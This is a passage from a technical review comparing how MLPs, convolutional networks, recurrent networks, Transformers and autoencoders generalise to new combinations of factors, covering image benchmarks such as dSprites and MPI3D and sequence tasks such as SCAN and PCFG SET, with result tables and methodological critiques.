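On new combinations of factors, the plain convolutional model scored 44 points higher than the MLP on dSprites and 31 points higher on MPI3D. The MLP did about as well on random splits, scoring 81.1 against the convolutional model's 82.3 on dSprites and 97.0 against 99.8 on MPI3D, so its problem was specific to new combinations. On the new dSprites combinations, it did worse than a network that always predicts the average value of each factor.

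The convolutional models' lead disappeared on Shapes3D, where nearly every model scored close to 100. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, the wall and the object are mostly in the same place in every picture. An MLP can get the floor colour from a few fixed pixels, so it would gain little from sharing weights across positions. On MPI3D, by contrast, a network has to locate the robot's finger before it can identify the colour at the tip. The MLP and the plain convolutional model also scored about the same, 75.3 and 75.9, on a fourth dataset of generated celebrity faces that vary in age, smile and hair colour. That would fit the same explanation if the faces are roughly aligned.

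CoordConv's near-perfect score on dSprites with limited rotation is consistent with the argument about reading positions, since this split depends on position and orientation. The comparison is not controlled, because CoordConv also had different layers from the plain convolutional model. On MPI3D it scored lower than the plain model, with a wide margin of error (27.7 ± 19.3), but on the synthetic version of that dataset it scored higher (41.2 against 23.0).

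The rotation-equivariant model also builds in equivariance to rotations in steps of 45 degrees. It had the best from-scratch score on MPI3D but failed to learn the task on dSprites, where it scored only 33.7 even on a random split. Schott and colleagues traced errors of this kind to the horizontal and vertical positions and suspected that convolutions pass on spatial information poorly.

The pixel-by-pixel model applies one small network to each pixel and its coordinates, then averages the results. It shares weights but has no filters that cover several pixels. It still beat the MLP on both versions of dSprites and on MPI3D, which suggests that weight sharing helps even without local filters. The coordinates may also have contributed.

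### The 2025 study at c = 1

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models, including newer convolutional designs and vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses *attention* to combine information from any of them, with weights that depend on the patches' content. The same learned parameters apply to every patch, but attention has no built-in bias towards neighbouring patches. The Swin transformer restores some locality by limiting attention to small windows.

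The final version of each network is the one with the best accuracy on a reserved 10% of the training data, so the held-out combinations do not affect the choice. In the pair-wise experiments, the chosen version's test accuracy was on average about nine points below the best reached at any time during training, so differences of a few points between architectures mean little.

The next table shows exact-match accuracy (%) for models trained from scratch at c = 1, averaged over three runs. The first column of numbers is the MLP's accuracy on new images of familiar combinations.

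| Dataset | MLP, familiar combinations | MLP | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-small | Swin-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 87.2 | 2.0 | 24.7 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 19.0 |
| I-RAVEN | 98.8 | 6.8 | 28.1 | 3.8 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 68.8 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| Cars3D | 41.8 | 4.5 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 31.1 |
| MPI3D | 18.6 | 1.4 | 45.5 | 54.9 | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| CLEVR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 11.8 |

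Convolutional models beat the MLP in almost every comparison, but no single family leads on every dataset. DenseNets lead on dSprites, Cars3D and MPI3D, ConvNeXts lead on I-RAVEN and Shapes3D (ConvNeXt-base reached 88.5%), and ResNet-152 leads on CLEVR with 39.4%. The convolutional models had learned all of these tasks, since their accuracy on familiar combinations was close to 100%, except on Cars3D, where it ranged from 86% to 94%.

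The top score on dSprites, DenseNet-121's 56.1%, is uncertain because its standard error is 13.5 points, which means a standard deviation of about 23 points across three runs. The two larger DenseNets varied much less between runs and scored about 36%, close to ConvNeXt-base (35.2%) and below the larger Swin model (37.7%).

Convolution usually helps, but I-RAVEN is a clear exception. DenseNet-121 identified every factor correctly in images with familiar combinations, but in only 3.8% of the test images, fewer than the MLP. In the pair-wise experiments, also on I-RAVEN, DenseNet-121 reached 59.7% and ResNet-50 only 35.0%, the reverse of their order in the table. A ranking of convolutional models on one split may therefore not hold on another, even with the same images.

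### Whether the MLP had a fair chance

The MLP's low scores on Cars3D, MPI3D and CLEVR are weak evidence about recombination, because the MLP had not learned the tasks. On CLEVR it got no image completely right, even in training, although always giving the same answer would be right for about one image in 144. Its first layer is listed as taking 64 × 64 pixels, but the CLEVR images were 128 × 128, so a mismatch in the set-up may be the cause.

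The MLP was also far smaller than the models it was compared with. ResNet-101 has 43.5 million parameters, about 40 times as many as the MLP has on colour images, so the results don't separate the effect of convolution from those of size and depth.

Some results are less open to this objection. In the pair-wise experiments the network has to predict only two factors, and the MLP learned to do this on MPI3D, with 96.3% accuracy on familiar combinations. It scored only 3.3% on held-out combinations, while the from-scratch convolutional models scored between 34.9% and 50.3%. The pattern was the same on I-RAVEN and Shapes3D, where the MLP was at least 99% accurate on familiar combinations but scored 6.9% and 21.3% respectively on held-out ones, below every from-scratch convolutional model.

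The dSprites split at c = 3 is close to a direct test of translation equivariance. An image goes into the test set only if it shows an ellipse or heart that is larger than the smallest size and lies beyond the first four positions on both axes. The training set therefore includes large hearts only near two of the edges, but it includes squares of every size, and the smallest hearts, at every position. A network that can recognise a large heart near those edges and infer position from squares has learned everything needed to handle a large heart elsewhere.

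Convolutional models trained from scratch scored between 82.7% and 100% on this test. The MLP scored 0.7%, although it scored 78.1% on familiar combinations. The two Swin models scored 50.1% and 60.4%. Since an exact match also requires the correct horizontal and vertical position, deep convolutional models evidently can learn to identify positions and apply that ability to other shapes.

Size alone does not explain the gap between MLPs and convolutional models. The plain convolutional model of Schott and colleagues had about as many parameters as their MLP and still did much better on dSprites and MPI3D. Earlier results from *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues, 2020), which compared networks of about equal size, point in the same direction. The networks had to classify rows of small squares as all red, all blue or mixed. Training rows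 had one or two squares, and test rows had three, five or seven. This tests longer compositions, not held-out combinations in the narrow sense.

ResNet-18 did best on the longer rows. A two-layer convolutional model did well on the shorter rows but poorly as they grew. The MLP seems to have learned to average the pixel values, so it labelled mixed rows as all red or all blue. In other tasks, Klinger and colleagues kept the length the same and replaced the objects, for example training on rows of squares and testing on rows of five-square shapes. All the networks did poorly on these substitutions, even in short rows.

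### Differences among convolutional models

The choice of convolutional model can matter as much as the choice between convolution and an MLP. The table compares the 11 convolutional models trained from scratch at c = 1 with each other and with the MLP. It leaves out CLEVR, where the MLP's training failed.

| Dataset | Lowest and highest convolutional score (%) | Spread (points) | Average lead over the MLP (points) |
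|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 20.3 and 56.1 | 35.8 | 28.6 |
| I-RAVEN | 3.8 and 44.9 | 41.1 | 19.5 |
| Shapes3D | 74.5 and 88.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Cars3D | 25.9 and 40.4 | 14.5 | 30.3 |
| MPI3D | 36.9 and 57.9 | 21.0 | 44.4 |

The average lead clearly exceeds the spread only on Cars3D and MPI3D, the two datasets in the table on which the MLP did not learn the task. On the other three, the spread is about as large as the lead or larger. All 11 models share weights across positions, so weight sharing cannot explain the differences between them.

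Depth is one candidate, but its effect is inconsistent across datasets. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 40.1% on I-RAVEN and from 24.7% to 39.4% on CLEVR, but fell from 85.5% to 74.5% on Shapes3D.

Another possible explanation is the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. Camposampiero and colleagues replaced the usual functions with one that multiplies negative numbers by a learnable factor. In the pair-wise experiments, this raised ResNet-50's score by 13 points on average over four datasets. On I-RAVEN the gain was 31.5 points, which brought ResNet-50 to about 66%, close to ConvNeXt-small's 68.8%. A change unrelated to locality or weight sharing can therefore close most of the gap between two convolutional families. But the same change lowered DenseNet-121's score by 21 points on I-RAVEN and made ConvNeXts slightly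 worse on average.

The vision transformer results also make it hard to credit convolution itself. On most datasets the Swin models scored within the range of the convolutional models or near its lower end, and they came last on CLEVR apart from the failed MLP. The original vision transformer was tested only in the pair-wise experiments, where it scored 24.3% on MPI3D, 31.1% on Cars3D, 57.9% on I-RAVEN and 74.7% on Shapes3D, compared with 3.3%, 6.1%, 6.9% and 21.3% for the MLP. It has no stack of small filters, but it applies the same weights to every patch. Its results, like those of the pixel-by-pixel model, suggest that weight sharing is more important than local filters, though it is also far larger and deeper than the MLP.

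### Shape with size

The pair-wise experiments on dSprites hold out only combinations of shape and size. Three shapes and six sizes give 18 combinations, and the split removes about 10% of them, or roughly two. Nearly all the networks trained from scratch were at least 95% accurate on familiar combinations, and most reached 100%. On the held-out combinations, 8 of the 11 convolutional models scored exactly 0% in all five runs. The MLP and the three vision transformers also scored 0%, although one of the Swin models had not learned the task.

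The exceptions were WideResNet with 0.1%, ResNet-50 with 10.8% and ResNet-152 with 17.8%. ResNet-50's standard error was also 10.8 points. The mean and the standard error are equal only when a single run scores above zero, so one of its five runs must have scored about 54% and the other four 0%. The same architecture and training data can therefore lead to different solutions, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

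Camposampiero and colleagues report that the pair of shape and size was difficult for almost every architecture on every dataset that has both factors. They suggest that this pair may be intrinsically harder to classify, possibly because the two factors interact in the image. In low-resolution images, enlarging a shape also changes its outline, so the features that identify a small heart may not identify a large one. However, a separate-pathway model averaged 84% on this pair in dSprites.

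Camposampiero and colleagues extended a ResNet-101's training to up to 240 times the original number of steps on selected pairs of factors from dSprites, I-RAVEN and Cars3D, to see whether it would eventually switch from memorising to a general rule. Its accuracy on held-out combinations either levelled off below 100% or got worse.

The difficulty with this pair also contributes to the drop between c = 2 and c = 1 on dSprites. At c = 2, training includes large hearts in some positions, and ResNet-50 scored 88.3% and ConvNeXt-small 98.7%. At c = 1, training includes no large hearts, and the scores fell to 24.7% and 33.8%. But large hearts make up only about a quarter of the c = 1 test images, going by the published split, so the models must also have failed on other pairs, such as a shape or size with a position.

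That calculation depends on a figure that may be a misprint. The published split reserves positions 14 and above on each axis, which would leave about 32% of the images for training instead of the intended 60% or so. Reserving positions 24 and above would leave 59%, and large hearts would then make up about two fifths of the test. If 14 is correct, part of the drop at c = 1 comes from having less training data.

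### Failed training runs

Some of the published averages include runs in which training failed. On I-RAVEN at c = 2, ConvNeXt-base has 0% accuracy even on its training images. ConvNeXt-small averages 33.1% on its training images with an equally large standard error, so only one of its three runs worked. Its published test score of 2.7% therefore averages one run at about 8% with two failures. The MLP and WideResNet rows have the same pattern. These rows are not reliable evidence of how the architectures recombine factors, and they would make the easier test look harder than it is.

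Some low scores at c = 2 have another cause. Swin-tiny trained normally and was 99.9% accurate on familiar combinations, but scored 1.9% on the held-out ones, compared with 28.0% at c = 1. On I-RAVEN, a higher similarity index did not always make the test easier.

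## Encoder-decoder models for sequences: convolution, recurrence and attention compared

Researchers have also tested convolutional models on sequences, usually against recurrent networks and Transformers instead of MLPs. Nearly all the networks in these tests are sequence-to-sequence encoder-decoders, so the results show the effect of building the encoder and decoder in different ways, but provide much less evidence on whether dividing a network into these two parts helps.

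### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. The commands use 13 words and the outputs use six actions. In "jump left after walk twice", "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "after" reverses the order of the two parts. The correct output is

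WALK WALK LTURN JUMP

The command "jump around right" requires eight actions, a right turn and a jump repeated four times. As with exact match, an output counts as correct only if every action is correct.

In the *jump* split, the training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, along with the full range of commands for "walk", "run" and "look". The test set consists of 7,706 longer commands that contain "jump". A network could fit the training data by learning either that the word "jump" means JUMP or that the one-word command does. The nearest equivalent in images would be a shape that appears in training in only one colour, size and position.

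*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) added the *around right* split. Its training set includes commands such as "jump around left" and "turn opposite right", but never "around right". This split is closer to the held-out combinations in the image tests, since "around" and "right" each occur in training with other words.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each word. In the basic encoder-decoder version, the encoder's final state represents the whole command. The decoder starts from that state and writes one action at a time. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps. Some encoder-decoder models add attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's state after each word, not only the final one.

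Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of these networks and trained each about five times. On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best version got 99.8% of new commands right. One network reached about 93% after training on 4% of the commands. On the jump split, the best version averaged 1.2%.

The encoder's final states suggest a reason for the failure. The state for "run" was similar to those for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The state for "jump" had a similarity of at most 0.15 to the state for any other training command. The network had not learned that "jump" was the same kind of word as "run", so training on "run twice" did not help it with "jump twice".

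When "turn left" was the command that appeared only in isolation during training, the best network scored 90.3%. It probably did better than with "jump" because the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left", also contain the action LTURN, so the decoder was often trained to produce it within longer sequences. When "jump" was the isolated command, JUMP appeared only in the output of "jump" itself.

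When Lake and Baroni added 8, 16 or 32 different longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, 77.8% and 88.4% respectively. The 2018 result is therefore evidence that recurrent networks need more examples, not that there is a fixed limit on what they can recombine.

### A convolutional encoder-decoder

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, took a convolutional encoder-decoder designed for translation and trained it on the same splits. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs. The GRU scores come from *Jump to better conclusions* (2018).

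| Model | Random split | Jump | Around right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GRU | 100.0 | 12.5 | no score |
| Convolutional model | 100.0 | 69.2 | 56.7 |

Weight sharing alone can't explain the gap, because recurrent networks share weights too. They apply the same update after every word, but its result also depends on the current state, which carries some information about every word read so far. The word "twice" therefore has a different effect on the state after "jump" than after "walk and jump". A convolutional layer processes only a short window of words at a time. Stacking layers widens that window, so that n layers with filters of width k cover n(k − 1) + 1 words. Six layers of width 5 cover 25 words, well over the nine in the longest SCAN command.

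The convolutional model also has more routes from input to output. Each decoder layer has its own attention, which retrieves the original word vectors (embeddings) as well as the encoder's processed outputs. A decoder could in principle take the verb's identity from the word vector and the instruction to repeat it from the processed output. Dessì and Baroni tested versions with attention in only some of the decoder's six layers. Accuracy barely changed on the random split but fell sharply on the other two, except that one reduced version did as well as the full model on each.

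Translation equivariance makes it easier to recognise "jump" at a new position in the command. But it does not help with new words, just as it does not help with new colours in an image, so the network cannot use it to infer that "jump" combines with "twice" in the same way as "run" does.

The errors suggest that the network had not learned general rules. It carried out "jump left after walk" correctly, but on "jump left after run" it left out the jump. It also handled "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right". SCAN uses "walk" and "run" in exactly the same ways, so a network with a general rule for "after" or "around" would treat them alike. The errors were also spread fairly evenly over all the words. If the network had failed to learn only one rule, such as the one for "thrice", they would have clustered on commands with that word.

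The comparison with recurrent networks is not well controlled. The best convolutional model had about four times as many parameters as Lake and Baroni's best overall LSTM. Dessì and Baroni also tried about 2,500 settings, and the table shows the best result on each split. The best setting across all splits scored 60.7% on jump and 53.3% on around right. Choosing among so many settings can't explain the whole gap to the recurrent score of 1.2% on jump, but size and depth may have contributed. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, later repeated the jump test and got lower scores from convolutional models: 14%, 26% and 36% with filters of width 3, 5 and 8. Their LSTMs and Transformers scored about 0%.

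Wider filters did better on the jump split in both studies, which fits the idea that processing several words together helps a network learn patterns such as "X twice". On the around right split, however, Dessì and Baroni got their best results with a wide encoder and a decoder of width 1, and could not explain why.

Convolution's advantage did not extend to longer outputs. On a split that tests action sequences longer than any in training, the convolutional model scored near 0%, while the best recurrent network had reached 20.8%. The convolutional model learns a separate embedding for each position, so it has no trained embeddings for positions beyond the training range.

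### Held-out pairs in PCFG SET

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) compared an LSTM, a convolutional model and a Transformer on an artificial language called PCFG SET. The Transformer relies on attention between words, without recurrence or convolution, and gets word order from positional encodings.

An input in PCFG SET is a list of functions to apply to strings of symbols. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. In "echo remove_first D K , E F", "remove_first" removes the first string, D K, and "echo" then repeats the last symbol of E F to give E F F. There are ten functions and 520 symbols, and the functions can be nested to any depth. The dataset has about 100,000 items, with lengths and nesting depths similar to those of English sentences.

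The systematicity test excludes four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat" and "append swap", from training. Each function still occurs with other functions. The table gives average scores over three runs, in per cent.

| Test | What it measures | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | new items from the same distribution | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | held-out pairs of functions | 53 | 56 | 72 |
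| Productivity | more functions than in any training item | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, common synonym | same answer when a synonym replaces a function | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Substitutivity, rare synonym | the same, with a synonym seen only in one-function inputs | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Localism | same answer when the model works out the inner parts first | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | tendency to apply a rule to exceptions during training | 68 | 79 | 88 |

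The Transformer did much better on held-out pairs than the LSTM or the convolutional model. The convolutional model scored higher than the LSTM, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the Transformer's lead comes from having learned the task better, but it also kept 78% of its ordinary accuracy on held-out pairs, while the other two models kept about two thirds.

Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned frequent pairs of functions as single units. A model that treats "repeat copy" as one operation can do well on ordinary items but has no operation for a pair it has never seen. This resembles a network that fuses shape and size into one code. The low localism scores also fit this explanation, because a model that worked from the inside out would give the same answer whether or not it received the parts one at a time.

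In both the rare-synonym test and the jump split, the new word occurs only in the simplest inputs. Yet the Transformer was consistent on 90% of the synonym items, whereas Transformers score close to zero on jump. One likely reason is that the synonym appears with a different string of symbols each time, which shows the network how the word affects varied inputs, while "jump" always appears in the same one-word command with the same output. The measures also differ, because consistency does not require a correct answer.

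The models were not matched in size, and Hupkes and colleagues took the models' settings from earlier translation work without tuning them. They warn against drawing general conclusions about the three architectures from the scores.

### The dispute over what the networks prefer

The training data in SCAN and PCFG SET are complicated, so it is hard to see which preference leads to a given score. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a much smaller task, in which each of 40 input symbols has its own output symbol and the word "thrice" before an input symbol means its output is repeated three times. Networks are trained on all 40 symbols alone and on either 6, 24 or 36 of them with "thrice", then tested on "thrice" with the remaining symbols. A network that composes outputs three copies, while one that memorises outputs a single copy.

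The table shows the percentage of training runs in which the network composed correctly on every test item. Embedding size is the number of values that represent each symbol.

| Model | 24 examples, embedding size 16 | 36 examples, size 16 | 36 examples, size 64 | 36 examples, size 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| LSTM with attention | 0 | 0 | 95 | 85 |
| Convolutional model | 13 | 75 | 100 | 95 |
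| Transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Kharitonov and Chaabouni also used a more sensitive measure, *description length*. They trained each network to give either compositional or memorised answers to the test items, adding one item at a time, and added up how unlikely each new answer was under the network's predictions. A lower total means that kind of answer is easier for the network to learn. With six examples of "thrice", the convolutional model's total was lower for memorisation (30 against 132), but with 24 it was lower for composition (14 against 85). The LSTM with attention had a lower total for composition only with 36 examples, and the difference was small (62 against 71). The Transformer's total was much lower for memorisation throughout.

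Kharitonov and Chaabouni describe these preferences as robust because only 3 of 136 settings reversed one. But raising the embedding size from 16 to 64 took both LSTMs from 0% to 95%, closing almost the whole gap between them and the convolutional model. A comparison at size 16 alone would be misleading about what recurrence can do.

Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, found another problem, which is that the test set shrinks as the training set grows. Training on 36 of the 40 symbols leaves only four test items, while training on 24 leaves 16. A network that was right 93% of the time on each item, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on four items in 75% of runs but on 16 items in only 31%. The size of the test could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of more training examples.

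Wilson and Frank increased the number of symbols to 100 and always tested on the same half of them. Almost no network now followed a single pattern on every item. Only three of 300 convolutional models did, and only one of those patterns was correct. Many outputs were neither correct nor memorised. LSTMs and Transformers often gave three copies of a wrong symbol, so they had learned that "thrice" requires three symbols but not which one to repeat. With more examples, the correct answer became the convolutional models' most common response.

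This change made the task harder in another way. Thirty-six examples cover 90% of 40 symbols but only 36% of 100, so a network has much less evidence that "thrice" applies to every symbol. The new results therefore do not isolate the effect of test size.

A second disagreement concerns Transformers. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on four strings such as "aaaabaaaa", with the middle symbol as the answer, and concluded that Transformers prefer a hierarchical rule that finds the middle of a nested structure. But in their test strings, the middle symbol was also the rarest. When Wilson and Frank moved the rarest symbol away from the middle, 79% of Transformers output the rarest symbol in every case and none consistently output the middle one. Convolutional models mostly output the fifth symbol, as they had in the earlier study. A network can thus appear to follow a sophisticated rule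 if the test doesn't distinguish it from a simpler one that gives the same answers.

Wilson and Frank then returned to SCAN. On the ordinary jump split, only convolutional models got any appreciable share of the test right, and their scores were low. In a new split, training included "jump" in every context except those where "twice" or "thrice" applied to it. LSTMs, convolutional models and Transformers all got most of the held-out commands right. The networks did worse on commands where "jump" came directly before "twice" or "thrice" than on longer ones such as "jump opposite right twice". Wilson and Frank suggest that the networks rely on which words they have seen next to each other, since "jump twice" never occurs in training but "right twice" does.

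The result agrees with Lake and Baroni's experiment with added "jump" commands. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) also reports near-perfect scores from standard models after simple changes to the training distribution. The large advantage of convolution on jump therefore seems specific to training sets where a word never appears in combination with others. The architectures differ much less once the word appears in several combinations.

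### Position codes, copying and shared weights

Two Transformers can differ as much in compositional generalisation as a Transformer and a convolutional model. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) changed one part of the design at a time and trained small models from scratch. One of its tests was *COGS* (2020), in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences that use familiar words in new grammatical roles. The table gives the percentage of fully correct outputs on held-out items.

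| Design | PCFG SET, systematicity | SCAN, jump | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, absolute positions | 43.4 | 0.3 | 17.7 |
| Two layers, relative positions (attention bias only) | 10.2 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| Two layers, relative positions (bias and learned vectors) | 45.2 | 1.1 | 24.9 |
| The same with a copy mechanism | 54.1 | 0.9 | 47.4 |
| Six larger layers, with copying | 75.0 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
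| Six larger layers, with copying and shared weights | 82.8 | 0.0 | 45.4 |

Absolute position codes mark each word's position in the sequence. Relative codes mark the distance between two words, so two neighbours interact in the same way wherever they occur, much as in a convolutional model. The models in the last two rows also use relative positions between the output and the input. The copy mechanism lets the decoder take a symbol directly from the input instead of learning a separate rule for each one. This is useful in PCFG SET, where outputs consist of input symbols, and in COGS, where many words reappear in the formula.

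The weights in the last row are shared between layers, so every encoder layer applies the same operation, and so does every decoder layer. Ontañón and colleagues suggest that this suits tasks that require applying a few basic operations repeatedly, such as PCFG SET with its nested functions. Their best score on held-out pairs, 82.8%, is about 11 points higher than that of the much larger Transformer in Hupkes and colleagues' comparison.

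None of these changes solved the jump split, where no model in the main comparisons scored above 1.7%. Copying in this form could not help, because SCAN's output actions are different symbols from its input words. Ontañón and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of training contexts in which "jump" appears.

Implementation details and training time also affect results. Ontañón and colleagues could not reproduce some of their results in a second implementation until they matched the starting weights and the point at which each layer rescales its values. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) found that training until the network had fully learned the training set always raised average accuracy on the held-out parts of SCAN and COGS. Studies that stop earlier, as *COGS* did, may therefore underestimate their models.

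### Whether the encoder-decoder split helps

Almost all these comparisons keep the encoder-decoder arrangement and change the components inside it. In principle, this arrangement could help with recombination, because the encoder can process the whole command before the decoder produces any output, and the internal code between them could represent each part of the meaning separately. But the arrangement doesn't require such a code, and the decoder must still handle codes for combinations it never received in training.

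The alternative is a *decoder-only* model, the usual design for language models, which treats input and output as one sequence and processes both with the same layers. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested a Transformer close to this design. It merges the attention to input and output and uses the same weights for both halves, but keeps some of the original structure. On the "thrice" task with 36 examples and an embedding size of 64, it composed perfectly in 10% of runs, compared with none for the standard Transformer. By description length, both favoured memorisation, by 58 to 97 for the merged model and 69 to 103 for the standard one. Their preferences also matched on the study's three other tasks.

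Separating the encoder from the decoder made little difference to these Transformers' inductive biases. The evidence is limited, because both models did badly at composition. A fairer test would use a task on which at least one of them succeeds at it.

On COGS, Ontañón and colleagues instead removed the decoder and had the encoder attach five labels to each word, such as its grammatical role and the word it depends on. A fixed procedure then turned the labels into the logical formula. The best version scored 78.4%, while the best encoder-decoder reached 52.0%. They conclude that the encoder may be able to analyse new sentences correctly even when the decoder cannot write out the result.

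However, the output format changed at the same time. Labelling words ensures an output of the right length, and the fixed procedure handles work that the decoder would have had to learn. Accuracy also did not improve on every test. Compared with one of the stronger encoder-decoders, it rose from 0% to 95% on verbs seen only in the active voice during training and tested in the passive, and from 0% to 68% on more deeply nested prepositional phrases. But it fell from 77% to almost 0% on verbs seen only in isolation during training and tested as infinitives.

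Another experiment shows that an encoder and a decoder can communicate accurately without a compositional code. Perkins (2021), in *A Framework for Measuring Compositional Inductive Bias*, trained pairs of recurrent networks to communicate meanings with five attributes of ten values each. One network encoded the meaning as a message, and the other decoded it. When the messages could consist of probabilities instead of definite letters, the pairs recovered nearly every meaning, but similar meanings did not reliably get similar messages. The correlation between similarity of meaning and similarity of message was only 0.21 to 0.30, although even a fully compositional language does not get a perfect score on this measure.

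Perkins also proposes testing each half separately by measuring how quickly it learns a compositional language and scrambled versions of it. For example, applying one fixed reordering to the letters of every message should not affect how quickly a fully connected network learns, for the same reason that shuffling pixels does not affect an MLP. These tests could show whether a failure on held-out combinations comes from processing the input or producing the output.

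### Recent results on SCAN

Plain Transformers still fail the jump split when trained from scratch on its standard training set. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested two-layer models with four schedules for penalising large weights, and the models got every held-out command wrong under all four.

Other methods have largely solved the original splits. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% accuracy on SCAN for MIRAGE, a system trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN commands. At test time, MIRAGE also receives a library of SCAN patterns, so its score is not comparable with that of a network that has to learn the patterns from the jump training set. Adding the library to an ordinary Transformer's input lowered accuracy on the splits that test new words and helped only slightly with longer sequences.

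According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), methods with near-perfect scores on SCAN and similar tests need either extra training examples or drastic changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to work at larger scale. A third approach is meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks where the words have different meanings. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses the jump split only to check that its LSTM reproduces an earlier result, and runs its own tests on other grammar tasks.

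The jump and around right splits are also no longer the hardest versions of SCAN. *Maximum compound divergence* splits keep the frequencies of individual words similar in the training and test sets but make their combinations as different as possible. In *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a method that recombines training examples to make new ones scored 82% on jump and around right but less than 52% on the maximum compound divergence splits.

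Higher scores on SCAN do not necessarily carry over to real language. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) modified a Transformer in ways that greatly improved its results on SCAN. The modified model was no better than the standard one at ordinary translation with plentiful training data, but it improved accuracy by 14% on an English-French test designed to require new combinations.

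## Encoder-decoder models that reconstruct or generate images

The decoder in an image model generates an image, either to reconstruct the encoder's input or to match a description such as "small blue cube". Learning to generate images could help with recombination, because a code that represents shape and colour separately gives the decoder a simple way to generate new pairs of them. Standard autoencoders have mostly shown no such benefit. One explanation from recent theory is that researchers can build a decoder that must recombine factors correctly, but know of no comparable way to constrain an encoder.

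### How autoencoders work

An autoencoder's encoder g turns an image x into a short code, and its decoder f turns the code back into an image. Training minimises the average squared difference between the two images:

‖x − f(g(x))‖²

The autoencoders that Schott and colleagues trained compress up to 12,288 pixel values into ten numbers. This code is too short to store each pixel separately, so the network has to learn a compact description of what varies between images. For Shapes3D, the six factor values are such a description.

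However, the code does not have to store one factor per number. A network could store size plus hue in one number and size minus hue in another, and a decoder that undid the mixing would produce exactly the same images as if the two factors had been stored separately.

A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, adds noise and a cost. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that range. The training loss is

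reconstruction error + β × the sum of ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) over all the code numbers

A code number that carries no information has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and adds no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 carries precise information and adds a penalty of about 3.8. Training therefore pushes the network to use few code numbers and to give similar images similar codes. The β-VAE strengthens this pressure with the weight β, which is intended to produce a *disentangled* code, in which each number represents one factor.

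Without further assumptions, training on single images can't guarantee a disentangled code, so some methods train on pairs of images. In Ada-GVAE, the two images differ in a single factor. In SlowVAE, most factors change little or not at all from one image to the other. PCL also learns from pairs, but it has no decoder and trains an encoder to tell real pairs from mismatched ones.

### Reading the code and judging the picture

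One way to test an autoencoder is to give it an image of a held-out combination and train a small network to predict the factors from the code, which tests the encoder. Another is to inspect the output image. Errors in that image can come from the encoder or the decoder, unless the experimenter bypasses the encoder and gives the decoder the correct factors directly.

Accurate image reconstruction is also hard to interpret. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) points out that a network might achieve it by learning to copy its input, which would reveal nothing about how the latent code is organised.

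Incorrect reconstructions can show which factor a model gets wrong. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022), autoencoders were tested on reconstructing Shapes3D objects with combinations of colour and shape held out of training. The standard models mostly got the colour right but often drew the shape paired with that colour in training.

### Autoencoders on the composition splits

Schott and colleagues used the first kind of test. They trained the encoders without factor labels, then used the labels to train an MLP on the frozen codes. The table gives R² × 100 on the same composition splits as before, with the plain convolutional model for comparison.

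| Model | Has a decoder | dSprites | dSprites, limited rotation | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | yes | 0.1 | 4.3 | −6.2 | 99.6 |
| Ada-GVAE | yes | −1.4 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 99.4 |
| SlowVAE | yes | 20.7 | 58.9 | −16.6 | 97.2 |
| PCL | no | 27.1 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 93.6 |
| Convolutional model trained on labels | no | 33.1 | 53.3 | 34.7 | 100.0 |

On MPI3D, all three autoencoders did worse than a network that always predicts each factor's average. Their codes did contain much of the relevant information for familiar combinations, since the β-VAE scored 79.4 and SlowVAE 89.0 on random splits.

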